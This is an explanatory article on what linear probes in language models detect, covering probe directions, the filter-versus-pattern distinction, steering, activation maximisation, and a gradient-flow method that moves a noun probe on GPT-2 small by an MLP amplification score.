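# Moving a linear probe by gradient flow to find out what it detects

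## What does a linear probe measure, and why can its label be wrong?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network. They use it to test whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a photograph contains a horse. Probes take little compute and are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces their use on language to about 2015. Checking whether a probe succeeds is easy, but it is much harder to determine what a successful probe detects.

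*In search of natural features* (Dmitry Vaintrob, 2026) suggests that one might find out what a probe detects by letting it move to a direction that is special to the network. Vaintrob tried this with a noun probe on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the probe ended at a direction that responds to abstract nouns. Whether that direction is a "noun feature", and whether it shows what the original probe detected, depends on what "noun feature" and "detect" mean.

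### Activations and directions

GPT-2 small takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes probabilities for the next token. At each of its 12 layers, it holds a vector of 768 numbers for each token. Each of these vectors is called an activation.

The layers do not start afresh each time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its own output to. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, which is how the activation at "mat" can come to carry the fact that "the" stood just before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Leaving out constants, it computes

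new x = x + W_out σ(W_in x)

where x is the activation, W_in turns its 768 numbers into 3,072, and W_out turns those back into 768. Between the two matrices stands σ, a nonlinear function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to about zero. Because of σ, an MLP can treat a strong signal differently from a weak one, which no purely linear layer can do.

None of the 768 coordinates is special on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So researchers look at directions. A direction u is a vector of length one, and an activation's component along it is the dot product u · x, the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of the two vectors. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by both their lengths.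 It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04. A cosine of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, is therefore far above what random directions give, even though it looks low.

### Training a noun probe

To build a noun probe, one labels a large number of tokens as nouns or non-nouns, runs the text through GPT-2 small, and saves the activation of each token at a chosen layer. The network itself stays fixed. The usual next step is logistic regression, which looks for a weight vector w and a constant b such that

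p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

comes close to 1 for nouns and close to 0 for everything else. Training lowers the average of −log p over the nouns and −log(1 − p) over the other tokens. A token with a score w · x + b above zero then counts as a noun. The direction of w is what matters afterwards. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, throw its length away, because with few examples and many dimensions the two classes separate perfectly, and the weights can then grow without limit.

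The difference-of-means probe is even simpler to build. Its direction is the average activation of the nouns minus that of the other tokens, w = μ(noun) − μ(other), and its boundary is halfway between the two averages.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give very different directions. Suppose one coordinate of the activation holds the noun signal plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. Logistic regression will subtract the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, which puts heavy weight on a coordinate that carries no information about nouns. The difference of means gives that coordinate no weight. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) favors the difference of means for work on causes, on the ground that its direction has more influence on a model's output.

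Some older experiments by Fabien Roger point to the same conclusion. Roger took pairs of prompts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", swapped only the component along a candidate gender direction, and checked whether the prediction swapped too. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the direction of an ordinary probe mostly failed. The difference of means did almost as well as RLACE, a method that did well on the test but takes hours to run. Ordinary probes did better in GPT-2 XL, though.

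High accuracy shows that a linear readout of the label exists at that layer, on text like the test text. Probes are kept linear because, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains, a nonlinear classifier could succeed by drawing complicated boundaries that match no direction in the network. But accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If a fifth of the tokens are nouns, a probe that never outputs "noun" is right 80% of the time. Probes can also recover a good deal of information from a network with random weights. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes for 164 distinctions on the residual stream of one model. Median accuracy was 65% before the model had any training and 99.8% or more at the trained checkpoints, where roughly nine in ten of the distinctions reached 99%. When nearly all probes score that high, accuracy can't distinguish a good noun direction from one that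 merely correlates with nouns.

### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the word to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three working definitions and were only tentative about the one they preferred. Judging a probe's label requires a stricter definition, in which a feature is a property that the network itself represents and uses. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, so an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

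A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1 and the first feature is present at strength 10, the component along the second direction is 1 even when the second feature is absent. A nonlinear layer can filter out such small components. Vaintrob's amplification score builds on this possibility by comparing how much a layer amplifies large and small components along a direction.

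Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common tool for pulling superposed features apart. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which the directions d come from a dictionary of many thousands and all but a few of the strengths f are zero for any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Nobody supplies labels during this training, so somebody has to attach them afterwards.

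### Reading a direction

Vaintrob used both of the usual ways to find out what a direction does. One is to run a lot of text through the model, compute the component along the direction at every token, and list the tokens where it is largest, called the top-activating tokens. If these are "freedom", "belief" and "justice", a researcher would label the direction "abstract nouns".

The other method is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running and seeing how the generated text changes. Steering is one kind of intervention. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024), for example, looks for a few activation vectors that can be rescaled to change the model's completion of "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy", and argues that interpreting a model first requires being able to intervene on it successfully.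 The top-activating tokens show which inputs produce a large component along the direction, while steering shows how that component affects the output, so the same word may not describe both.

Labels drawn from token lists are imprecise even about which inputs activate a latent. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE latents, has two machine-written labels for one latent in GPT-2 small. One refers to the word "noble", and the other to nobility and noble qualities in general. Representing a word is different from representing a subject. The labels for another latent differ more, since one describes continuous movement and the other describes flows of money or information.

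### Where a probe's label comes from

Researchers name a probe before training it. A name like "noun probe" therefore describes the training data, but the trained probe may detect something else in that data.

Take "The cat is on the mat" again. Both nouns come straight after "the", and nothing else does. A probe that had only sentences like this to learn from could score perfectly by reading position after "the". Real text is less tidy, but nouns in it still differ from other tokens in many ways at once. Function words such as "of" are far more frequent than almost any noun, and a capital letter in the middle of a sentence usually means a name. Most awkward of all is the word itself. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe can recover the category as a by-product of recognising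 the word. (Control tasks, in which a probe must learn random labels for words, exist to catch the memorising of words.)

The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of nouns. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If it is trained on names of politicians against names of other people, it cannot distinguish "politician" from "political". With random tokens as the negatives, it cannot distinguish "politician" from "person", because few random tokens concern people. Likewise, a noun probe whose negatives are mostly commas, articles and prepositions may well detect content words in general, not nouns specifically.

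Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate a probe can be when it learns only from a concept's correlates, using the image network ResNet50. For horses, for example, they trained a probe, collected pictures without a horse that it wrongly accepted, and then trained a second probe with those pictures as the positive examples. Across 148 concepts, these second probes reached 74% accuracy on the real concept without ever training on a true example, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of that similarity is expected because the first probe's errors became the second one's training examples, but the 74% accuracy is hard to explain that way.

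A probe can rely partly on correlated features even when the network has a clean noun signal that would be enough alone, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Consider an example with two coordinates, one for "noun" and one for "comes after *the*". The nouns are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the other tokens are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The noun coordinate alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1 between the boundary and the nearest points. But at those nearest points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the second coordinate has the same sign as the first, so using both moves the points farther from the boundary. A probe that weights the coordinates equally classifies all four correctly with a margin of √2, about 1.41, which is the widest possible. Logistic regression on separable data tends toward the direction with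 the widest margin, so it ends up weighting noun and position equally, with no gain in accuracy. When the classes overlap, correlated features can also raise accuracy, which strengthens the pull toward a mixture.

### Three questions in one phrase

"What does the probe detect?" can mean at least three things. First, it can mean which inputs raise the score, which a sufficiently large and varied sample of tokens can show. Second, it can mean which information in the activation the score depends on. Two probes might accept the same tokens in every text anyone has tried, even though one score depends on word identity and the other on context. Third, it can mean which variable of the network the probe matches, that is, whether the network computes some quantity to make its predictions and the probe's score rises and falls with it.

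Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for activations to represent a property. They should carry information about the property, the system should use that information for its task, and it should be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding illustrates the third criterion with a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical. The model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If that is right, a probe that matches the model's own variable should give "waltzes" a low noun score, even though the word is a noun. So the more accurate of two probes may be the worse match to the network, and accuracy cannot, even in principle, establish which variable the network uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the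 requirement about error but has a stricter one about use, which is that a represented property should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks.

A probe can draw on information that the network barely uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could easily read nesting depth from small models trained on balanced brackets, yet deleting the probe's directions had almost no effect on behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Putting the SAE sum into the probe's score gives w · x ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …, so each latent has a weight in the probe. Of the 100 latents with the largest weights, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 latents from the shared group flipped 13%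 of the answers, against 6% for an equal number that only the probe weighted heavily. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% on held-out data. Part of the gap also comes from ranking latents by weight alone, which ignores how strongly each is active; a selection that took activity into account flipped 17.6%. A probe's weights therefore carry some information about the network's variables, but they are a poor guide to them.

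Vaintrob proposes moving the probe in small steps that raise a score computed from the network, until it reaches a high-scoring direction. We then treat this direction as the feature behind the probe and interpret it by looking at its top-activating tokens and by steering with it.

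## What do you get by maximising a probe's own score?

The simplest quantity to maximise when moving a probe would be its own score, w · x. The constant b shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which activation scores highest. One could search for that activation and treat it as the purest example of what the probe detects. The result depends on which activations the search may consider.

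### Over all unit vectors

Doubling an activation doubles its score, so the search needs a limit on length. Suppose the activation x must have length one. Then its score w · x is |w| times the cosine between w and x, so the highest-scoring activation is w/|w|, the probe's direction.

Gradient flow reaches this answer from almost anywhere. The gradient of w · x with respect to x is simply w, wherever x happens to be. To keep the length at one, the flow removes the part of w that lies along x:

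dx/dt = w − (w · x)x

If c is the cosine between x and w, this gives dc/dt = |w|(1 − c²), which is positive unless c is 1 or −1. The cosine therefore keeps rising until x points along w, and there is no other local maximum. The flow doesn't move if it starts at the probe itself or exactly opposite to it.

So the ascent returns the probe's own weight vector, including any faults in it. The probe in the earlier four-point example weighted "noun" and "comes after *the*" equally, and its ascent would end at a direction that weights them equally. The calculation also uses nothing from GPT-2, so the same w attached to a different network would give the same end point. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) makes the general point that the weight vector is the direction in which a classifier's output rises fastest, which need not be the direction in which the data change when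 the property changes.

### Over typical activations

The unit vector along w may also look nothing like an activation that the network produces. One fix is to search only among activations typical of the data. If we subtract the average activation from each x, the covariance matrix Σ has the average of xᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. The quantity x′Σ⁻¹x, where x′ is x written as a row, is then a squared distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. A move of a given length away from the average counts as a smaller distance along a direction in which activations vary a lot than along one in which they hardly vary. Requiring x′Σ⁻¹x to be at most 1 confines the search to an ellipsoid.

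A change of variables solves the new problem. Write x = Σ^½ z, where Σ^½ is the symmetric square root of Σ. The limit on x becomes |z| ≤ 1, and the score becomes (Σ^½ w) · z. By the argument above, the best z points along Σ^½ w, which gives

x = Σw / √(w′Σw)

The maximiser now points along Σw instead of w. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate of the activation and the probe's score, so Σw describes how activations change, on average, as the score goes up.

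Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call w a filter and Σw a pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter describes how to combine the channels of a brain recording to extract a signal, and a pattern describes how that signal appears in the channels. Researchers in neuroimaging often read a classifier's large weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task.

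Their smallest example is the noise-cancelling case from before, now with two recording channels, a signal s and a disturbance d such as a heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

The probe w = (1, −1) recovers s exactly. Let s and d be independent, each with variance 1. The variance of x₁ is 2, the variance of x₂ is 1 and their covariance is 1, so

Σw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The pattern puts the signal in the first channel only and omits the noise-cancelling weight on the second. Maximising the score over unit vectors would give (0.71, −0.71), an activation that combines a strong signal, s = 1.41, with a disturbance of −0.71 that adds nothing to the score.

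Noise-cancelling weights can be positive and large. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding them cancels some of it. This raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92. You therefore can't tell where the signal is from the size or sign of a weight. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes that such noise, when present, largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

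The filter and the pattern point the same way only in special cases, such as when all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, if features are linear, the vector that represents a feature can differ from the vector that reads it out. In another special case, the two vectors coincide because both must have length one and the readout, which is their dot product, must be exactly 1.

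### From logistic regression to the difference of means

The same calculation accounts for much of the gap between logistic regression and the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, work it out for the Fisher discriminant, the linear probe that best separates two class averages relative to the spread within each class. Let Δμ be the difference between the averages, Σ_W the covariance within the classes and π the share of positive examples. The discriminant is w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, and the total covariance is Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμ′. Multiplying the two gives

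Σw = (1 + π(1 − π) Δμ′Σ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The expression in brackets is a single number, so Σw points along Δμ. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction as the discriminant if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. Under those conditions, searching for the typical activation that a logistic noun probe scores highest just gives the direction of the average noun activation minus the average non-noun activation, which you can compute without training a probe.

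The result doesn't justify multiplying every probe by Σ. Suppose that, in the two-channel example, nouns differ from other tokens only in s. The difference of means then points along (1, 0), which is already the pattern. Treating it as a filter and multiplying by Σ gives (2, 1), which brings the disturbance back in. Repeating the multiplication would pull almost any starting probe towards the direction of greatest variance in the data, whatever the probe's label. Vaintrob's flow also uses the covariance, because its lengths and angles are defined with a whitened metric, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions.

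Real language models show the predicted gap. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained 150 probes on two models of seven and eight billion parameters, covering 25 reasoning tasks and three layers in each model. Each probe took an activation from the model's written-out reasoning and predicted whether copying it into a run without such reasoning would produce the right answer. The pattern and the difference of means were nearly the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weight vector was far from both, and its median cosine with the pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

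The size of the gap varies a lot between datasets, though. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of the four comparisons. It was 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more and the logistic boundary had turned to classify the difficult cases. Training choices probably matter too, because a strong penalty on large weights discourages a logistic probe from cancelling noise and pushes it towards the difference of means.

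Sadeghi and Becker tested which directions best detect a concept and which best steer a network towards it. They built a continuous family of directions running from the discriminant to Δμ, and used each one for both tasks. They compared steering directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay at least as close to Δμ as the best detecting ones. This fits the idea that steering should follow the pattern, but Δμ itself isn't always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27–56% more strongly than Δμ, although the advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for detecting and steering matched.

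### Probes that disagree with each other

Noise-cancelling weights also help explain why two probes for the same property often point in different directions. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes, each on a different set of 500 examples from the same distribution. The average cosine between two of them was only 0.25. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For the least similar pair of versions, the median cosine between weight vectors was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. For the patterns and the differences of means, it was 0.99.

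People also report that probes trained with different random seeds differ. Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights has a single best solution, which a seed that sets only the starting weights can't change. The seed can matter if it also selects the training examples, or if training stops early. Without a penalty, the starting weights can matter too. Five hundred examples span at most five hundred dimensions of a space with several thousand, and gradient descent never changes the weights along a direction in which the training data have no component. The probe's random starting values in those directions remain after training, without affecting its score on any training example.

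A low cosine between two probes can therefore exaggerate their disagreement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes for different kinds of truth, such as truth by definition and truth within a work of fiction. Activations in their main model have 8,192 coordinates, but the data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. They replaced the ordinary cosine between two probes A and B with a version weighted by the covariance of the test data:

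w_A′Σw_B / √((w_A′Σw_A)(w_B′Σw_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores. It explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

This instability is a practical problem for a method that starts from w. Two noun probes that rank tokens almost identically may start far apart in activation space and flow to different end points. Starting from the difference of means should remove much of that variation. But stability alone doesn't show that the network uses a direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate steering direction for each question from the averages of its successful and failed activations. Steering with these directions raised one model's accuracy from 46% to 85%, but steering with their average over all the questions in a task left it at 46%.

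### A richer idea of "typical"

A covariance matrix describes only roughly which activations are realistic. It measures how widely activations spread in each direction but doesn't capture finer structure, such as separate clusters for different kinds of token. An ellipsoid drawn around several clusters also contains the empty space between them.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, learned the distribution directly. They trained a diffusion model, the kind that many image generators use, on one billion residual-stream activations they collected from a Llama model. Training mixes each activation with random noise in varying proportions, and the diffusion model learns to undo the mixing. The trained diffusion model can turn pure noise into new activations or repair an unrealistic one. To repair an activation, Luo and colleagues mix it half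 and half with noise, then remove the noise in 20 steps.

Nobody can judge an activation by eye, so the diffusion models had to be checked in other ways. One check was the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the smaller Llama, the best diffusion model scored 0.53, against 1.99 for activations rebuilt by an SAE and a floor of 0.22 between two sets of real activations. But averages and covariances only describe an ellipsoid, so this distance can't show that the model has captured anything finer. A harder test was to put the repaired activations back into the larger Llama. Its prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the SAE's versions.

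Luo and colleagues used these repairs to improve steering. In one example, they steered towards an SAE latent for scientific testing methods. The model got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for" until they added the repair, after which it wrote a grammatical sentence about official testing methods. One could apply the same repair while maximising a probe's score, to keep the search among realistic activations. The result would probably resemble the activation of a real high-scoring token. That would be easier to interpret than w, but it would still depend only on the probe and the distribution of activations, not on what the later layers do with the direction.

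### Over inputs

Activation maximisation keeps the direction w fixed and searches for an input, such as an image or a piece of text, that maximises the score w · x(input). The network's earlier layers compute x, so the result depends on the network, unlike the result of the ascent over unit vectors.

The technique comes from work on images, where Dumitru Erhan and colleagues described it in 2009. One starts from random noise, calculates how the score changes with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Maximising the score of a unit in an early layer produces simple repeated patterns, while doing so for a unit in a deep layer produces recognisable objects or scenes. Unrestricted ascent tends to end in fine-grained noise, so researchers blur or rescale the picture as they go. Like the ellipsoid, these steps keep the search near inputs that could plausibly occur.

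Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Don't trust your eyes* that these pictures can mislead. They altered networks so that a unit behaved as before on natural images but produced an arbitrary, unrelated picture under maximisation. This works because optimised pictures differ enough from photographs for the network to handle the two separately. The researchers found that even unaltered networks process optimised pictures very differently from natural ones. They also proved that, without strong assumptions about a network, the pictures guarantee little about its behaviour on other inputs. They suggested building networks with enough structure to make the pictures reliable. For a network that already exists, the easier safeguard is to check each picture against the natural images that score highest.

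Text is also hard to optimise because tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. *Language Model Features*, an undated page on a personal website, instead optimises the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input, and then converts the result back into tokens. In Llama this mostly produced one word repeated, such as "called" five times. The larger Llamas produced the same words in their early layers, as did an untrained Llama. The first three coordinates gave the first three entries in Llama's vocabulary, in order, which looks very much like a by-product of the procedure.

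Single tokens can be checked exhaustively, since GPT-2 small has only 50,257 of them and running them all takes about two seconds. The page reports this search for four coordinates, and the highest-scoring tokens included "Claud" and "Peb". Gradient ascent on the embeddings had returned different tokens, as did a variant that kept the input closer to a real token. So the gradient method missed the best inputs even in a case small enough to check completely. Exhaustive search is impractical for longer texts because each added token multiplies the number of candidates by 50,257. Building a text greedily, one best token at a time, gave strings such as "watched watched watched watched".

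Such strings score highly but hardly resemble anything in the model's training data. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson et al., 2024) describes a search for prompts that activate a chosen component while remaining fairly probable as text. The algorithm uses gradients to suggest token replacements, tests them in the model, and keeps the best prompts at different trade-offs between activation and fluency. It works for any direction in activation space, so one could apply it to a noun probe. The result would improve on a list of top-activating tokens by including prompts that no existing corpus contains.

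Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, optimise the label instead. They ask a second language model, Llama 3 8B, whether a given word in a sentence is an example of a concept, but replace the concept's name with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture's weights until the answers match the feature's activations, with extra terms that favour a single, natural-sounding token. For a feature active on animals, the mixture settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. For a number feature it settled on "number", and for a Chinese-text feature it settled on the Chinese word for "Chinese".

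A feature active only on mammals was labelled "animal" when the training text contained few other animals, and "mamm" once Schulz and Fallows added more. Probes have the same problem with negative examples. A feature for palindromes was labelled "a", because Llama 3 couldn't recognise palindromes even when the prompt named the concept correctly. All these features were artificial, either on or off, with a known right answer of roughly one word. Even if the method worked perfectly on a noun probe, it would most likely return "noun", because the probe was trained to match that label. Any reliance on word identity or position would stay hidden as long as the text was similar to the training text.

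### Where new information could come from

Searching over inputs can help show which tokens raise a probe's score, and the covariance can help separate noise-cancelling weights from signal, but neither tests whether the network uses the direction. To test that, a flow has to maximise a score that measures something the network does, and use the probe only as its starting point. Vaintrob's amplification score is one candidate. Another comes from MELBO, a method that looks for steering vectors that cause large changes in later layers.

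The choice of score also affects what we can learn from an end point. When a probe maximises its own score, its only attractor is itself, so two different probes never end in the same place. A score computed from the network, however, is the same for every probe. *in search of natural features* reports that more than a hundred thousand starting activations flowed to just four directions. We can still learn something from where a noun probe ends, but many vectors unrelated to nouns will end there too.

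## How is a probe moved by gradient flow?

Vaintrob's amplification score measures how one MLP layer treats a direction, and the idea behind it comes from signal processing.

### The noise gate

An electric guitar with a distortion pedal hums even when nobody touches the strings. Sound engineers deal with this using a noise gate, which blocks any sound quieter than a threshold set just above the level of the hum. When the guitarist plays, the gate opens and everything passes through, including the hum.

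Superposition creates similar noise in a network, because features that are present produce small components along the directions of absent ones. A layer could act as a noise gate for "noun" by enlarging the big components that nouns produce and shrinking the small ones that other features produce. This would use some of the layer's weights, so Vaintrob takes it as a sign that the direction matters to the network.

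An MLP's neurons, the 3,072 numbers between its two matrices, can behave rather like gates themselves. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports that removing one direction from the residual stream of the language model Phi-2 raised the share of neurons firing at one layer from about 1% to about 9%. This is consistent with neurons being almost fully on or off, which other work also reports for GPT-2. But a direction usually involves many neurons, so its score has to add up their effects.

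### The amplification score

Let F(x) = x + W_out σ(W_in x) be the activation after the layer. Its Jacobian, J(x), is a 768 × 768 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is how fast output coordinate i changes as input coordinate j changes. If we nudge x by a small amount ε along a unit vector v, the output changes by about ε J(x)v, and its component along v changes by about ε v′J(x)v.

The number v′J(x)v is the layer's gain along v. A gain of 2 means that the layer doubles a small change along v, a gain of 1 that it leaves the change alone, and a gain of 0 that it wipes the change out. Because σ is nonlinear, the gain depends on x. We can therefore choose a threshold τ, divide a sample of activations into those with a component above τ and the rest, and compare the average gain in the two groups:

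A(v) = mean of v′J(x)v where v · x > τ − mean of v′J(x)v where v · x ≤ τ

This formula is reconstructed from Vaintrob's prose description, so the code in the denoising-tomography repository may differ in details. Vaintrob also subtracts the score of random vectors, but this shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the flow.

If the layer were linear, J would be the same matrix for every activation, so the two averages would be equal and A(v) would be zero for every direction, however much the layer amplified it. A positive score therefore requires the layer to be nonlinear.

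The residual connection also cancels out of the score. The layer adds the MLP's output to x, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of the MLP alone. The identity contributes v′v = 1 to both averages, and subtracting the averages removes it. As a result, two rather different layers can both score 1. A layer with a gain of 2 on large components and 1 on small ones amplifies the signal and leaves the noise as it was, while a layer with gains of 1 and 0 keeps the signal and removes changes in the noise.

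We can also write the score neuron by neuron. Suppose neuron i reads along r, which is row i of W_in, and writes along o, which is column i of W_out. Let s_on be the average slope of σ at this neuron over the activations above the threshold, and s_off the average over the others. The neuron's contribution to the score is

(r · v)(o · v)(s_on − s_off)

and A(v) is the sum of 3,072 such terms. A neuron contributes positively if it reads v, writes v with the same sign, and is more responsive when the component along v is large. So does a neuron that reads −v and writes +v. It fires when the component is strongly negative and pushes it back towards zero, which lowers the gain in the group below the threshold.

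The factor s_on − s_off measures a correlation. Suppose a neuron fires mainly on capital letters, and tokens with a large noun component often have them. If the neuron also reads and writes the noun direction a little, it adds to that direction's score, even though the noun component doesn't turn it on. So a high score doesn't prove that the layer gates the signal by its size.

Ordinary GPT-2 rescales each activation before it enters the MLP. This step, called layer normalisation, would make J vary even if σ were linear. Vaintrob mostly worked on the layer-6 MLP of a GPT-2 small that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had retrained to work without layer normalisation.

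### Following the score uphill

The gradient ∇A(v) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. As before, we remove the part of it that lies along v, to keep the length at one:

dv/dt = (I − vv′)∇A(v)

Here I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by I − vv′ subtracts the component along v, leaving only the part perpendicular to v. Under this flow the score rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the right-hand side, so it never falls. The motion stops only where the gradient has no component perpendicular to v.

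A computer follows the flow in small steps of size η:

u = v + η(I − vv′)∇A(v), then new v = u / |u|

The division is necessary because even a small straight step leaves the sphere slightly.

When v turns, some activations cross the threshold from one group to the other, and in a finite sample the score jumps each time. One remedy is to replace the sharp threshold with a smooth one, and another is to keep the groups fixed during a step and sort the activations again afterwards. If M is the average Jacobian above the threshold minus the average below it, then A(v) = v′Mv, and with fixed groups the gradient is (M + M′)v.

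If the groups stayed fixed, almost every starting direction would lead to the direction with the largest value of v′Mv, which is the leading eigenvector of the symmetric part of M, or to its exact opposite. More varied end points are possible only because M depends on v.

### A layer with two neurons

A small example shows how the flow behaves. Let activations have two independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. The MLP has two neurons and adds

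u₁ relu(u₁ · x − 1) + u₂ relu(u₂ · x − 1)

to the activation, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron does nothing until the component along its own direction exceeds 1, and then adds the excess. We also set τ = 1, so that about 16% of activations count as having a large component along any given direction.

The gain along u₁ is 2 for every activation above the threshold and 1 for every activation below it, so A(u₁) = 1. The same holds for u₂.

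Now take the direction 22.5° from u₁ towards u₂. Its squared components along u₁ and u₂ are 0.854 and 0.146, and these are the neurons' weights in the score. The first neuron fires on 76% of the activations above the threshold and 4% of the rest. The second fires on 33% and 13%. The score is therefore

0.854 × (0.76 − 0.04) + 0.146 × (0.33 − 0.13) ≈ 0.64

At 45° each neuron has a weight of one half and fires on 53% of the activations above the threshold and 9% of the others. The score there is about 0.45, the lowest between u₁ and u₂, so a direction halfway between two gated directions is a worse gate than either.

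Two probes at 40° and 50° are 10° apart and have a cosine of 0.98, so they'd normally count as nearly the same probe. The one at 40° scores 0.46. With a step size of 0.5 and the groups fixed during each step, it turns to about 37°, 32°, 24°, 13° and 4°, and after the sixth step it is within half a degree of u₁. By symmetry, the probe at 50° turns the other way and ends at u₂, which is perpendicular to u₁.

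An attractor is a direction where the flow comes to rest and to which it returns after a small disturbance, that is, a local maximum of the score. Both u₁ and u₂ are attractors. The direction at 45° is not. A probe placed exactly there wouldn't move, but the slightest turn would send it to one side or the other. An attractor's basin is the set of starting directions that flow to it, and 45° is the boundary between the basins of u₁ and u₂. (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) uses "basin" differently, for regions that activations occupy as they pass through a model's successive layers. Here it is the researcher's procedure that moves the vector.)

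The basins are wide. If we measure angles from u₁ towards u₂, the basin of u₁ runs from −90° to 45°. A probe that starts at −80° has a cosine of only 0.17 with u₁ but still ends at u₁. Reaching an attractor is therefore weak evidence that the original probe resembled it, and a researcher should at least report the cosine between the original and final probes.

Reversing a probe can also change the result completely. The score of −u₁ is −0.19, because the first neuron never fires when the component along −u₁ is above 1 but sometimes fires otherwise. In the quarter of the circle opposite u₁ and u₂, the exact score has two shallow local maxima, about 24° from −u₁ and −u₂, where it is only −0.18. If the groups are held fixed at each step, the flow from that quarter stops midway between −u₁ and −u₂ instead. Either way, the probe stops at a direction that the layer doesn't amplify in the intended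 sense, so an end point's score is worth checking before interpreting the direction.

The result also depends on τ. Along u₁ the score is 1 when τ matches the neuron's threshold, but 0.32 at τ = 0 and 0.86 at τ = 2. So using a single threshold gives higher scores to directions whose gates open near it.

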